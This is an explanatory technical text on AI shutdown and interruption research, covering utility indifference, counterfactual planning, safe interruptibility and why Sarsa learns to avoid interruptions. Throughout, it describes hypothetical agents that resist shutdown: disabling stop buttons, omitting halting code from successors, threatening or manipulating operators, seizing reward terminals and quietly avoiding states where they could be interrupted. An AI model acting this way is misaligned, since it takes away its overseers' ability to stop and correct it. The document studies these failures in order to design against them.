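An agent with the correction f has no reason to make the things it builds obey the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10 points, and the effort of making the machines halt when the button is pressed subtracts 1. The shutdown utility is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going.

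| Choice | Utility without a press | Shutdown utility after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the machines halt | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the halting code out | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the code out because the correction, which has to make both cases equal, compensates it for the full damage. Soares and colleagues proved that any gain in normal utility, however small, outweighs any loss in shutdown utility, however large.

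The cause is the minus sign in front of U_S. The entry on utility indifference in Arbital, a website on AI alignment, warns against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function. It attributes a general form of the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who helped write the 2015 paper. They consider an agent that makes a series of choices, and its designer has two options. The correction can be a number that each later version of the agent recalculates, without the present version taking this into account. The present agent will then disagree with its later versions about what the correction should be, and may try to stop them from changing it. Or the designer can build the recalculation into the utility function, so that the agent foresees it. The agent then knows that any loss in U_S will raise its compensation, and it behaves as if U_N were its only goal. If it can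 rewrite itself, it will not bother to keep its shutdown function.

Armstrong's theorem suggests that his own version, with the chance device, does not avoid the problem with successors, although Soares and colleagues wrote that it does. An agent that acts purely for u before the change will not give up any u to protect v. Armstrong acknowledged that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it. He thought a tweak might solve the problem but did not supply one.

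Armstrong and O'Rourke's ε could serve as such a tweak, although they proposed it for a different purpose. Suppose the correction leaves 1% of the shutdown utility in place and the chance of a press is 20%. If the agent leaves out the halting code, it loses an expected 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2 points and saves 1, so it writes the code. But because the agent now cares a little about its shutdown behaviour, it also has a stake in whether anyone presses the button. If the machines turn out to be impossible to stop, it will lose 10 points when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that.

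### Presses that follow bad news

The correction also rewards the lottery trick of linking presses to bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent that average after a press, so it expects 10 however the coin lands and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

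The agent may take wild gambles, however unlikely they are to succeed, and have the button pressed whenever they fail. If a device would press the button after a good outcome, such as a winning coin toss, the agent wants to remove the device. Soares and colleagues point out that if programmers tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. If the agent cannot reach the button, it may commit itself to destructive behaviour after every setback, so that someone else will press the button.

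They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, and the coin example shows how. The faulty correction is based on what the agent gets, on average, in the cases where nobody presses the button. A better one is based on what the agent would have got in this case if nobody had pressed it, which after tails is 0. The arm then brings an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula also gives this result, because V\*(R) starts from the actual history, including the tails. However, their theorem covers only a change at a fixed time.

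This repair requires a causal model that can predict what would follow if the button stayed up. Statistics alone are not enough, because once the arm exists, the button is always pressed when the coin lands tails, and the agent has no cases of tails without a press to average over. According to the Arbital entry, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed using such a model for a related design, which weighs the two utility functions by the probability of a press. They used the do() operation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which sets a variable directly and cuts its links to whatever normally determines it. Without do(), an agent that expects an asteroid to hit Earth could commit to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, and then treat the cases without a press as cases in which the asteroid misses. Setting the button with do() prevents this, because the agent then considers the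 asteroid equally likely to strike whether the button is up or down.

An agent that cuts the link between the coin and the button may have a distorted picture of the world. If an arm really does connect them, the agent will give little or no probability to the combination of events that actually occurs. The entry reports this as a suspicion and says that the consequences were still unclear.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* still describes the whole problem as unsolved. The mathematicians at MIRI's workshops found no really good idea. The post dismisses one unnamed fix as equivalent to a belief that nobody can ever press the button, which would lead the agent to terrify its users into pressing it after each setback. This criticism is right about corrections that average over the cases without a press, but too harsh on a payment calculated from the actual history, because the agent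 then gains nothing by linking presses to setbacks. But MIRI's researchers also wanted an agent that keeps the button's code and installs the same button in everything it builds, and such a payment gives it no reason to do either.

### Bets at terrible odds

In 2014, before the workshop paper appeared, Fallenstein found a problem that affects even Armstrong's version, in which the agent cannot influence the chance device. The agent acts as if the device will always block the signal, so it will bet on that at any odds. Suppose the signal gets through 99% of the time. The agent offers to pay an investor 100 if the signal gets through, in return for 10 if it is blocked. The bet is worth 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 10 = −98.9, but the agent values it at 10. Someone has to press the button to settle the bet, and the agent will readily arrange that because it no longer expects a press to lose it anything.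 The signal will probably get through, leaving other people with an agent that has a new goal but no money, because it has paid the investor.

Calculating the payment from the actual history helps here too. By the time of the change, the signal has got through and the agent owes the investor 100. V\*(R) includes this debt, so the agent sees the bet as a loss and declines it. But it would still bet at any odds that it will be pursuing its old goal in a year, because V\*(R) is calculated as if it will be. And if a press has side effects that matter to the old goal, such as a debt falling due, the agent is no longer indifferent to the press. A designer has to choose between an agent that ignores such side effects and can be exploited through them, and one that counts them and has a reason to interfere.

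### Planning in a model where the button does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) replaces compensation with a change to the model in which the agent plans. The agent learns how the real world works, then builds a second model that deliberately differs from it. It works out the best action in this "planning world" and takes the same action in the real one. For a stop button, the planning world contains the button, but pressing it has no effect on the agent. The agent therefore expects no loss from a press when it plans, and has no direct reason to prevent one. In the real world, separate code stops the agent when someone presses the button.

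Holtman describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can send it improved reward functions. An agent that plans with an accurate model has an incentive to take over the terminal. Given a choice between making 10 paperclips and typing in a function that awards it 10^10000 points at every step, it will type in the function, and it will fight anyone in its way even with only a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's safer design, the planning world scores all future steps with the current reward function. Typing in a new function does not change the scoring there, so the agent makes paperclips. When someone does send a new function, the agent starts planning with it.

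Holtman had earlier built an agent that behaves in exactly the same way by adding a balancing term to its reward, following Armstrong's 2015 method, but the new version's properties are easier to see. He draws the planning world as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no path leads from the agent's decisions through the terminal's signal to the agent's reward, the agent is indifferent to that signal, and a designer can check this by looking at the diagram. The arm in the coin example also becomes pointless, because the button does nothing in the planning world and pressing it after tails still leaves the agent with tails.

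Some incentives remain because the planning world contains models of people, and an agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening them until they help. If its model of human behaviour is accurate, it will find that threats work better once nobody can reach the stop button. Holtman advises watching for such a move and pressing the button first. He also includes an automatic stop that triggers when the agent's expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set limit, since a plan of coercion that was very likely to succeed would probably raise expected utility above that limit.

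The agent's indifference also covers only the terminal's signal, not the terminal's metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips or spare parts. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. This may work for a known factory and a known goal, but a designer would have to find every use the agent could have for the terminal in advance. In simulations of Holtman's earlier agent, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, and this affected what it did in the real world.

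Successors are as much of a problem here as they are for compensation. If the agent builds a helper, it designs it to score well in a world where the stop button has no effect, so it has no reason to give the helper a stop button. The limit on expected utility covers the two agents together and may stop the first before it has finished building the second. If the helper is already running, the limit stops only its maker. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such helpers in an emergency unsolved.

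## Overriding actions instead of editing rewards

Compensation adjusts the agent's goal, and the designer has to calculate each correction exactly. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed overriding the agent's actions instead. During an interruption, another policy chooses what the agent does, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The agent's observations stay accurate, its reward function stays the same, and the forced actions enter its experience as if it had chosen them.

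Armstrong called the earlier aim safe value change, in which people replace the agent's values and the agent should neither avoid nor trigger the replacement. He called the new aim safe policy change, in which people temporarily replace the agent's behaviour but leave its values as they are. The agent should still learn to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. The 2016 paper therefore assumes that the designers have already written the right reward function and only want to keep their own interventions from distorting what the agent learns. If the reward function is wrong, an operator can still stop the agent, but between stops it will keep getting better at pursuing the wrong goal.

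### Two ways to record a rainy trip

The warehouse robot recorded a trip cut short by rain as the same action as a successful trip, but without the reward, so it learned to stay inside. It treated being carried in by a human as another risk of going outside, like a slippery ramp.

Suppose the human presses a button instead, and the robot turns round and drives itself in without a box. Its experience now includes carrying a box in, which has always earned the reward for a box, and the separate action of driving in empty, which has always earned nothing. Both records are accurate, so carrying boxes doesn't look worse than it is.

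The interruption has to be an action the robot could take itself, because the forced actions come from the same set as its ordinary ones. A person who lifts the robot off the ground is part of its surroundings, so the robot can learn to avoid that person.

Orseau and Armstrong regard the override as half of a solution, which also needs a learning rule that ignores the empty drives. A robot that estimates the value of going out from what it usually does next will still count those drives, since they are now among the things it does.

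The override does not compensate the agent for an interruption, although some readers have understood it that way. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarised the method as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected before the interruption, which would be compensation. In the 2016 scheme, however, a robot that drives in empty gets no reward and learns that this action earns none.

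### Deleting the interrupted episodes

A programmer might prefer to erase every training episode in which someone interrupted the agent. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own, and they cite an example from the post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In the example, an agent chooses between action a, worth 0.3, and action b, worth 0.45, with a discount factor of 0.9.

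These values fit a task in which b always leads to an ending worth 1/2, while a leads to an ending worth 2/3 half the time and to one worth nothing otherwise. Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the worthless ending, and the program then deletes the episode. Only the good endings of a remain in the record, so the agent values a at 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and switches to it, even though a is the action that gets it interrupted.

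With these numbers, if the operator interrupts more than two-thirds of the agent's visits to the worthless ending, the agent will rank the actions wrongly no matter how long it trains. The problem is likely to be common, because operators mostly step in when something is going badly, so deleting the interrupted episodes removes mostly failures.

Deleting interrupted steps is harmless when the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turns out. El Mhamdi and colleagues used this fact for groups of agents that learn separately and cannot see one another's actions. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if their choices match. An interruption forces the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and plays 0 only when it explores, 10% of the time. The first agent then earns a point on 10% of the steps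 where it plays 0. If interruptions force the second agent to play 1 on half of all steps, that rate falls to 5%, so the first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 depends on the second agent's interruptions.

If each agent receives a signal whenever any agent in the group is interrupted, it can drop that step from its record, and the figure returns to 10%. This works because, before the step has a result, a random draw determines whether the override takes effect, so the remaining steps are a fair sample. If interruptions depend on where a step leads, dropping the interrupted steps can make the agent believe that some states are unreachable.

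Another way to correct for interruptions is to keep every episode but give more weight to those the agent would have been more likely to produce without interruptions. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that this can fail too. In his example, an agent chooses with equal probability between an action with reward −1 and one with reward −3, so the correct average is −2. Interruptions force the action with reward −3 and become more frequent during training. In episode n, the agent is free to choose with probability 1/(n log n).

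By episode 1,000, the agent is free about once in 6,900 times. If it takes the action with the smaller penalty for the first time in that episode, the episode gets a weight of about 6,900, while each of the 999 before it has a weight of about one half. The weighted average jumps to about −1.1. A variant of the method that divides by the number of episodes instead gives about −8.4. Such episodes become rarer but never stop, so neither estimate settles at −2. Armstrong proved that both methods find the correct values if the agent's freedom to choose shrinks slowly enough.

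### Showing the agent a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposed changing what the agent observes. It first considered simpler fixes. Hiding the button fails because the agent can still discover that its trials last longer and earn more after it locks a certain door. Switching off learning during an interruption does not help if the interruption ends the trial, because the agent still earns less in trials that end early. Extra reward for an interruption has to be the right amount and go to the right states.

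In their design, the button disconnects the agent from its body. Its sensor readings then come from a virtual copy of its surroundings, and its commands move a virtual copy of the robot. The agent continues its task and keeps collecting reward in the simulation while a human steers the real robot to safety by remote control.

Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid world, a simulated floor of square cells. The agent earns 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. Training lasts 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. A simulated human walks a circuit and sometimes presses a button, which sends the agent away from the goal in a random direction. The agent can walk to the button and disable it.

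| When the human uses the button | Reward per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training, with an ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulation and a gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with the simulation and an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent with the ordinary button had a strong reason to disable it. The agent that met interruptions only after training lost 4,312 points per trial to them, while the detour to the button takes away 22. That agent put up with the loss because it had finished learning before the first interruption. Orseau and Armstrong likewise note of their own scheme that a designer can train an agent to the optimum and add the override afterwards, and that the difficulty arises only if the agent keeps learning while people interrupt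 it.

Returning the agent from the simulation needs care because the real robot may be far from where the agent last saw itself. Riedl and Harrison therefore split the agent in two. One copy stops learning and steers the real robot back to work, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever observed, the program ends the simulation and gives the learning copy control of the robot.

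With an immediate return, the agent earned 209 points less than it would have without interruptions. It would have earned more by giving up 22 points to disable the button, but it did not learn this during training. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and stopped penalizing the agent for time away from the goal, it disabled the button every time. With the gradual return, it left the button alone in this version too.

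The agent's score of 9,967 includes reward for simulated work. The real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or on its way back. The simulation must also match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent has a reason to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent has a reason to get itself interrupted. A busy hospital or a street is harder to copy perfectly than a grid world, and a more perceptive agent would need a better copy. Orseau and Armstrong's override avoids this problem because it does not deceive the agent about its surroundings. Riedl and Harrison did not prove that their agent can never learn to disable the button, and they offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own circuits or code.

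### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme by three components.

- The initiation function I looks at everything that has happened so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption. It can respond to a signal from an operator's remote control, or to a sensor that detects a cliff edge. With a simple stop button, I is 1 while someone is pressing it and 0 otherwise.
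- The interruption rate θ is also between 0 and 1 and can change from step to step. It limits how often a call for an interruption takes effect.
- The interruption policy, written π^INT, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption.

The policy that the agent would follow without interruptions is the base policy π. Combining it with the scheme gives an interruptible policy, INT(π). After a history h, this policy takes action a with probability

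INT(π)(a | h) = θ × I(h) × π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h).

Suppose the warehouse robot is outside, its supervisor is pressing the button and θ is 0.8. Under the interruption policy, the robot always drives inside empty. Under the base policy, it carries a box 90% of the time and drives inside empty the other 10%, to explore. The robot therefore drives inside empty with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 and carries the box with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If nobody is pressing the button, I is 0 and the robot follows its base policy.

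Orseau and Armstrong remark that θ is the probability that the button works once someone has pressed it, not the probability that a human presses it. At θ = 0.8, the button works four times out of five, whether the supervisor presses it once a year or at every step. The designers set θ in the agent's own program, whereas p in the detonator design was the probability of an event in the world.

The distinction matters because safe interruptibility, by definition, requires θ to rise towards 1. If θ described the operator's habits, the theorems would apply only to people who pressed the button more and more often, until they were pressing it almost all the time. Because θ describes the agent, its rise means that the button becomes more reliable. Early on, the button sometimes fails so that the agent can explore.

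### What safe interruptibility requires

The override needs no proof, because the designers can add it to any policy. Even the robot that hides indoors from the rain would obey the button if anyone had a reason to press it. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems are about whether the base policy still becomes the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

To state this exactly, let π\* be the optimal policy when there are no interruptions. Let V_t(ρ, σ) be the expected discounted reward from step t onwards for an agent that has followed policy ρ until then and follows σ from then on. The gap at step t is

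gap_t = V_t(INT(π), π\*) − V_t(INT(π), π).

Both terms start from the same history, which the agent produced while people were interrupting it. The first is what an optimal agent could earn from that point if the interruptions stopped, and the second is what the base policy would earn. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of rates θ that tends to 1 and makes the gap vanish. Orseau and Armstrong define "vanish" in two ways:

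- strong: gap_t → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1;
- weak: (gap_1 + gap_2 + … + gap_t) / t → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

The strong version requires the base policy to become as good as the optimal one and stay that way, while the weak version allows lapses if they become rare enough. Suppose the base policy falls short of the optimal one by 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and matches it at all others. The policy fails the strong test because the lapses never stop. It passes the weak one because the average shortfall tends to zero. After 1,024 steps there have been only 11 lapses, an average of about 0.01 per step. Orseau and Armstrong need the weak version for agents that must explore forever.

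Starting both policies from the same history matters when mistakes are permanent. If the robot has driven off a loading dock and broken an arm, the definition compares it with the best that a robot with a broken arm could do. Damage that interruptions or early exploration have already caused therefore does not count against the base policy.

A safely interruptible agent comes to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. This resembles what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief, which made the agent in Armstrong's 2010 proposal plan as though its explosives were duds. The 2010 proposal produced this effect by editing the agent's utility function, which safe interruptibility leaves unchanged.

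The definition refers to a single best policy, which may not exist when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam's car is in front, and he often takes over to brake, except when Bob's car is too close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, and Adam becomes afraid to brake. His car still obeys him, but he can no longer take over when he needs to, for example in snow.

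For such groups, they proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which drops the requirement that agents reach an optimum. It requires that agents still try every action in every state infinitely often while θ rises to 1, and that what an agent learns from a given action in a given state, with given Q-values, does not depend on θ. This definition is easier to check but guarantees less. Interruptions can still push agents into some states more often than others, and if the group has several stable patterns of behaviour it could settle into, interruptions may influence which one it reaches.

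### An agent that plans around its interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's Theorem 7 states that the optimal policy π\* is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof is immediate, because if the base policy is already π\*, the two terms of the gap are equal at every step for any θ.

A policy chosen instead to earn the most reward given that interruptions will continue can fail even the weak test, as Orseau and Armstrong show in their Theorem 8. This goal is the usual standard in reinforcement learning, and they agree that it seems desirable. The proof uses a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in the first. In the second state, a gives 1 again and b gives nothing. Interruptions occur only in the second state, where they force the agent to take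 b.

Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If interruptions take effect on half of the steps in the second state (θ = 0.5), an agent that tries to take a every time gets 1 at once. Its next reward is 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25. Earning the full 1 at every later step would add only 0.5, so the total is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. The true value is lower because later interruptions also reduce its reward.

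| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 2 | less than 1.75 |
| Stay in the first state by taking b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, it could earn 2 by switching to a, but its policy would still earn 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap stays at 0.2. A different schedule for θ does not help. By the same calculation, always taking a is worth at most 2 − θ/2, which is below 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.4, and θ has to pass 0.4 on its way to 1.

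An operator could easily miss this failure, because a log of the agent's interruptions would be empty. The agent also earns more reward than a safely interruptible agent would while the interruptions last, so it would do better on a test that measured only reward. A designer who wants safe interruptibility has to accept the lower reward, because in this task the safely interruptible agent keeps walking into the second state and letting people stop it there.

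*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the 2016 agents as pursuing a hypothetical objective that ignores how interruptions will affect their future behaviour. The same approach can be a disadvantage if people also want to be able to change the agent's reward function. An agent that ignores such changes when it plans will let its users make them, but it will not protect the function from accidental changes, so a designer has to decide whether allowing the former or preventing the latter matters more.

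## Choosing a learning rule: Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Overriding an agent's actions keeps its experience accurate, but the agent still needs a rule for turning that experience into Q-values. Q-learning and Sarsa use formulas that differ in one term. Because of that difference, a Sarsa agent learns to avoid interruptions, while a Q-learning agent does not.

### One different term

Both rules use a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then replaces Q(s, a) with a mixture of the old value and a new estimate. The new estimate is shown here in square brackets, with the term that differs between the rules in bold.

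| Rule | New value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × **highest Q-value in s′**] |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × **Q(s′, a′)**] |

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. Both estimates add the reward just received to the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning values that state by the best action available there, and Sarsa by a′, the action the agent actually takes next. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items in its formula.)

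Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, classify Q-learning as off-policy because it can update its values from actions the agent never takes. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses only the actions the agent does take. The two rules would be identical if the agent always took the action with the highest Q-value. They differ when the agent takes another action because it is exploring or because someone has interrupted it.

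The two-state task from the proof of Theorem 8, which has a discount factor of 0.5, shows the difference. Action a always gives a reward of 1. In the first state, action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second, b gives 0, and interruptions force the agent to take it. We also assume here that both actions in the second state lead back to the first.

Suppose the agent's table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions, which are 2 for taking a in either state and 1 for taking b in the second. The agent takes a in the first state, collects 1, arrives in the second state, and an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning's new estimate for the first step is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the value doesn't change. Sarsa's estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, Sarsa lowers the value of a in the first state from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95, and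 it makes a similar change after every interruption.

### Why interruptions do not mislead Q-learning

Theorem 14 in Orseau and Armstrong's paper states that the base policy of a Q-learning agent is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The theorem requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state forever, even with interruptions, and that the base policy gradually stop exploring. The proof is only a few lines long because it relies on earlier results about Q-learning and therefore depends on their assumptions.

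The agent can keep trying every action in every state indefinitely only if there are finitely many states and actions and it can reach every state from every other. Orseau and Armstrong call such an MDP "communicating". A robot that drives off a loading dock and cannot get back up learns nothing more about the warehouse, so the theorem does not cover it.

Q-learning can't correct its estimate for an action the agent never takes, so interruptions also have to leave the agent some room to choose. If the button worked every time in the second state from the beginning, the agent would never take action a there, and that entry in its table would keep its initial value. If that value were 0, Q-learning would value a in the first state at 1.45 and b at 1.8, and the agent would avoid the second state.

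With enough exploration, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones. To see why, imagine an agent that knows its environment exactly and recalculates its whole table at once, using the formula

new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected highest Q-value in the next state).

The formula as printed in the 2016 paper leaves out γ, evidently by mistake. If every entry in the old table is wrong by at most d, then the highest value in any state is also wrong by at most d. The formula multiplies that error by γ and adds a reward that contains no error, so every new entry is wrong by at most γ × d. In the two-state task, an agent that starts with all zeros has a largest error of 2. The largest error falls to 1 after one round, 0.5 after two, and about 0.002 after ten.

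Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks errors in this way a contraction. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use Banach's fixed-point theorem to show that the operation leaves exactly one table unchanged and that repeating it leads to that table from any starting point. For the formula above, that table holds the optimal Q-values.

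A real agent does not know its environment and has to learn from single experiences, each of which may be unusually lucky or unlucky. To handle this, Orseau and Armstrong use a lemma that goes back to Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. Roughly, under this lemma the errors go to zero with probability 1 if the average update is a contraction and the noise is not too large. Orseau and Armstrong make three further assumptions here.

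- Rewards must lie between fixed limits, which keeps the noise under control.
- For every state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the n-th visit satisfies both conditions. If the rates shrank as fast as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the initial value would keep a weight of about 29% for ever. If the rate stayed at 0.1, the latest experience would always count for a tenth of the value, which would never settle unless the experiences were all alike.
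- The agent must store its Q-values in a table, so that changing one entry leaves the others alone. A neural network shares its parameters among many states, and changing its estimate for one of them usually changes others too.

The formula does not refer to the policy that gathered the data. When the agent takes b in the second state, it gets no reward and returns to the first, whether it chose b or the override forced it to. Both kinds of experience therefore move the entry for b towards the same correct value. The interruption rate θ affects how often the agent updates each entry, and so how fast it learns, but not the values it ends up with. For simplicity, Orseau and Armstrong assume in this part of the paper that the decision to interrupt and the forced action depend only on the current state, but they note that most of the results do not require this assumption.

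The last step is to show that accurate Q-values lead to optimal behaviour. In the first state of the example, the optimal Q-values are 2 for a and 1.9 for b. Once both estimates are within 0.05 of these values, a has the higher estimate, so a base policy that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses correctly. The same happens in every state of a finite task after some finite time. From then on, the base policy departs from the optimal one only when it explores. The theorem assumes that this exploration fades to zero, so the gap between the two policies does too. An agent that kept picking 10% of its actions at random would have the correct Q-values but would keep falling short of the optimal policy by a fixed amount.

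*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several published convergence proofs with gaps, including one whose main result turned out to be false. Zhang therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that Q-learning converges. His theorem covers any fixed policy that keeps visiting every state and action without falling into a regular cycle, provided the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. It therefore applies to an agent that picks its actions at random in the two-state task and loses control on half of its visits to the second state. That agent's Q-values for a and b in the first state converge to 2 and 1.9.

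Theorem 14 needs more than this, because θ rises and exploration decreases during training, so the policy that gathers the data keeps changing. Zhang expects that checking proofs for changing policies, and for Sarsa, will require major additions to his framework. The older proofs that Orseau and Armstrong rely on do allow the policy to change.

### What Sarsa learns instead

Without interruptions, Sarsa also finds the optimal policy. Singh and colleagues proved this for agents whose exploration fades but never stops so early that some action goes untried, a condition they call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Their proof writes Sarsa's new estimate as Q-learning's estimate plus an extra term:

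γ × (Q-value of the action taken next − highest Q-value in that state).

The term is zero when the agent takes the action it rates highest, and negative when it takes one it rates lower. As exploration fades, the average size of the term approaches zero, and the two rules agree in the limit.

Exploration makes the extra term fade during training, but interruptions make it grow. Each time the override forces b in the second state, the term is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, since b is worth 1 less than a there. This happens on a share θ of the visits, and safe interruptibility requires θ to rise towards 1.

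Orseau and Armstrong's Lemma 16 shows that Sarsa's update under interruptions is still a contraction, apart from some noise that disappears as exploration fades. The Q-values therefore do settle down, but they settle on a table that satisfies a different equation. In it, the value of the next state is

θ × I × (average Q-value of the forced actions) + (1 − θ × I) × (highest Q-value),

where I is the probability that the state calls for an interruption. In the example, I is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first.

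At θ = 0.5, one can work out the table by hand. Always taking b in the first state is still worth 1.8, since nobody interrupts the agent there. If that is the agent's best option in the first state, then in the second state a is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Interruptions make the agent take each action half of the time in the second state, so that state is worth 1.4 on average. Taking a in the first state is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7, which is less than 1.8 and confirms that b is the better choice there.

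| State and action | Q-learning | Sarsa, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First state, a | 2 | 1.7 |
| First state, b | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Second state, a | 2 | 1.9 |
| Second state, b | 1 | 0.9 |

The Q-learning agent keeps entering the state where people interrupt it, while the Sarsa agent avoids that state. The ranking does not depend on where the second state's actions lead. If action a kept the agent in the second state instead of returning it to the first, Sarsa would value a in the first state at about 1.63, still below 1.8.

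The Sarsa agent's preference changes at θ = 0.3. Below that rate, a is worth 2 − 2θ/3 in the first state, and the agent takes it. Above it, a is worth 1.95 − θ/2, which falls to about 1.45 as θ approaches 1. This is less than the 1.8 the agent gets for b, so it takes b. If an operator raised θ slowly, the agent would first learn the intended behaviour and then give it up as the button became reliable.

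This completes the proof of Theorem 15, which states that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The base policy comes to take b in the first state, like the agent in Theorem 8. Unlike that agent, it still explores and sometimes visits the second state, but less and less often, and the average gap again tends to 0.2.

Sarsa's estimate is accurate, since with θ at 0.5, taking a does bring 1.7 if the agent returns to b afterwards. Sarsa can even be preferable because it takes account of what will actually happen. Singh and colleagues describe a task with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, in which going right from the middle state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent never explores. But going right leads to a state where one wrong move loses a lot of reward. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, going left is worth 58.8 and going right 58.6. Sarsa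 would then learn to go left, while Q-learning would still learn to go right, a difference that matters when exploratory mistakes do damage, as when a robot falls. The same sensitivity leads a Sarsa agent to avoid its supervisor, because the rule treats random exploration and deliberate interruption alike.

### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong's repair separates these two causes. In Safe Sarsa, the agent draws an action a′ from its base policy in the new state and uses it only to update the table:

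Safe Sarsa uses the update Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is drawn from the base policy.

The formula looks the same as Sarsa's, but a′ no longer has to be the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces the agent to take b in the second state, the update for the previous step may still use the value of a.

Suppose the base policy in the second state takes a 95% of the time and b 5% of the time, to explore. Starting again from the table for a world without interruptions, Safe Sarsa's new estimate for a in the first state is, on average, 1 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1) = 1.975. Ordinary Sarsa at θ = 0.5 would take b on 52.5% of visits, so its estimate would average about 1.74. The agent's own exploration still lowers Safe Sarsa's estimate slightly, as it should in the three-state task, but the interruptions don't.

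Theorem 17 states that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense, under the same conditions as Q-learning. Because a′ comes from the base policy, θ does not appear in the equation that the final table must satisfy. That equation is the same as for ordinary Sarsa without interruptions, and its solution is the optimal table once exploration fades. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 14.

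Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later covered all three rules with one theorem. It applies to any table-based rule that draws a′ from some distribution over actions. If this distribution converges during training and some table is consistent with it, the Q-values converge to that table, given the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. Q-learning always draws the action with the highest current Q-value. Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, draws from the base policy, and ordinary Sarsa draws from the interrupted one. They classify Virtual Sarsa as on-policy, so they dispute that off-policy learning explains the difference.

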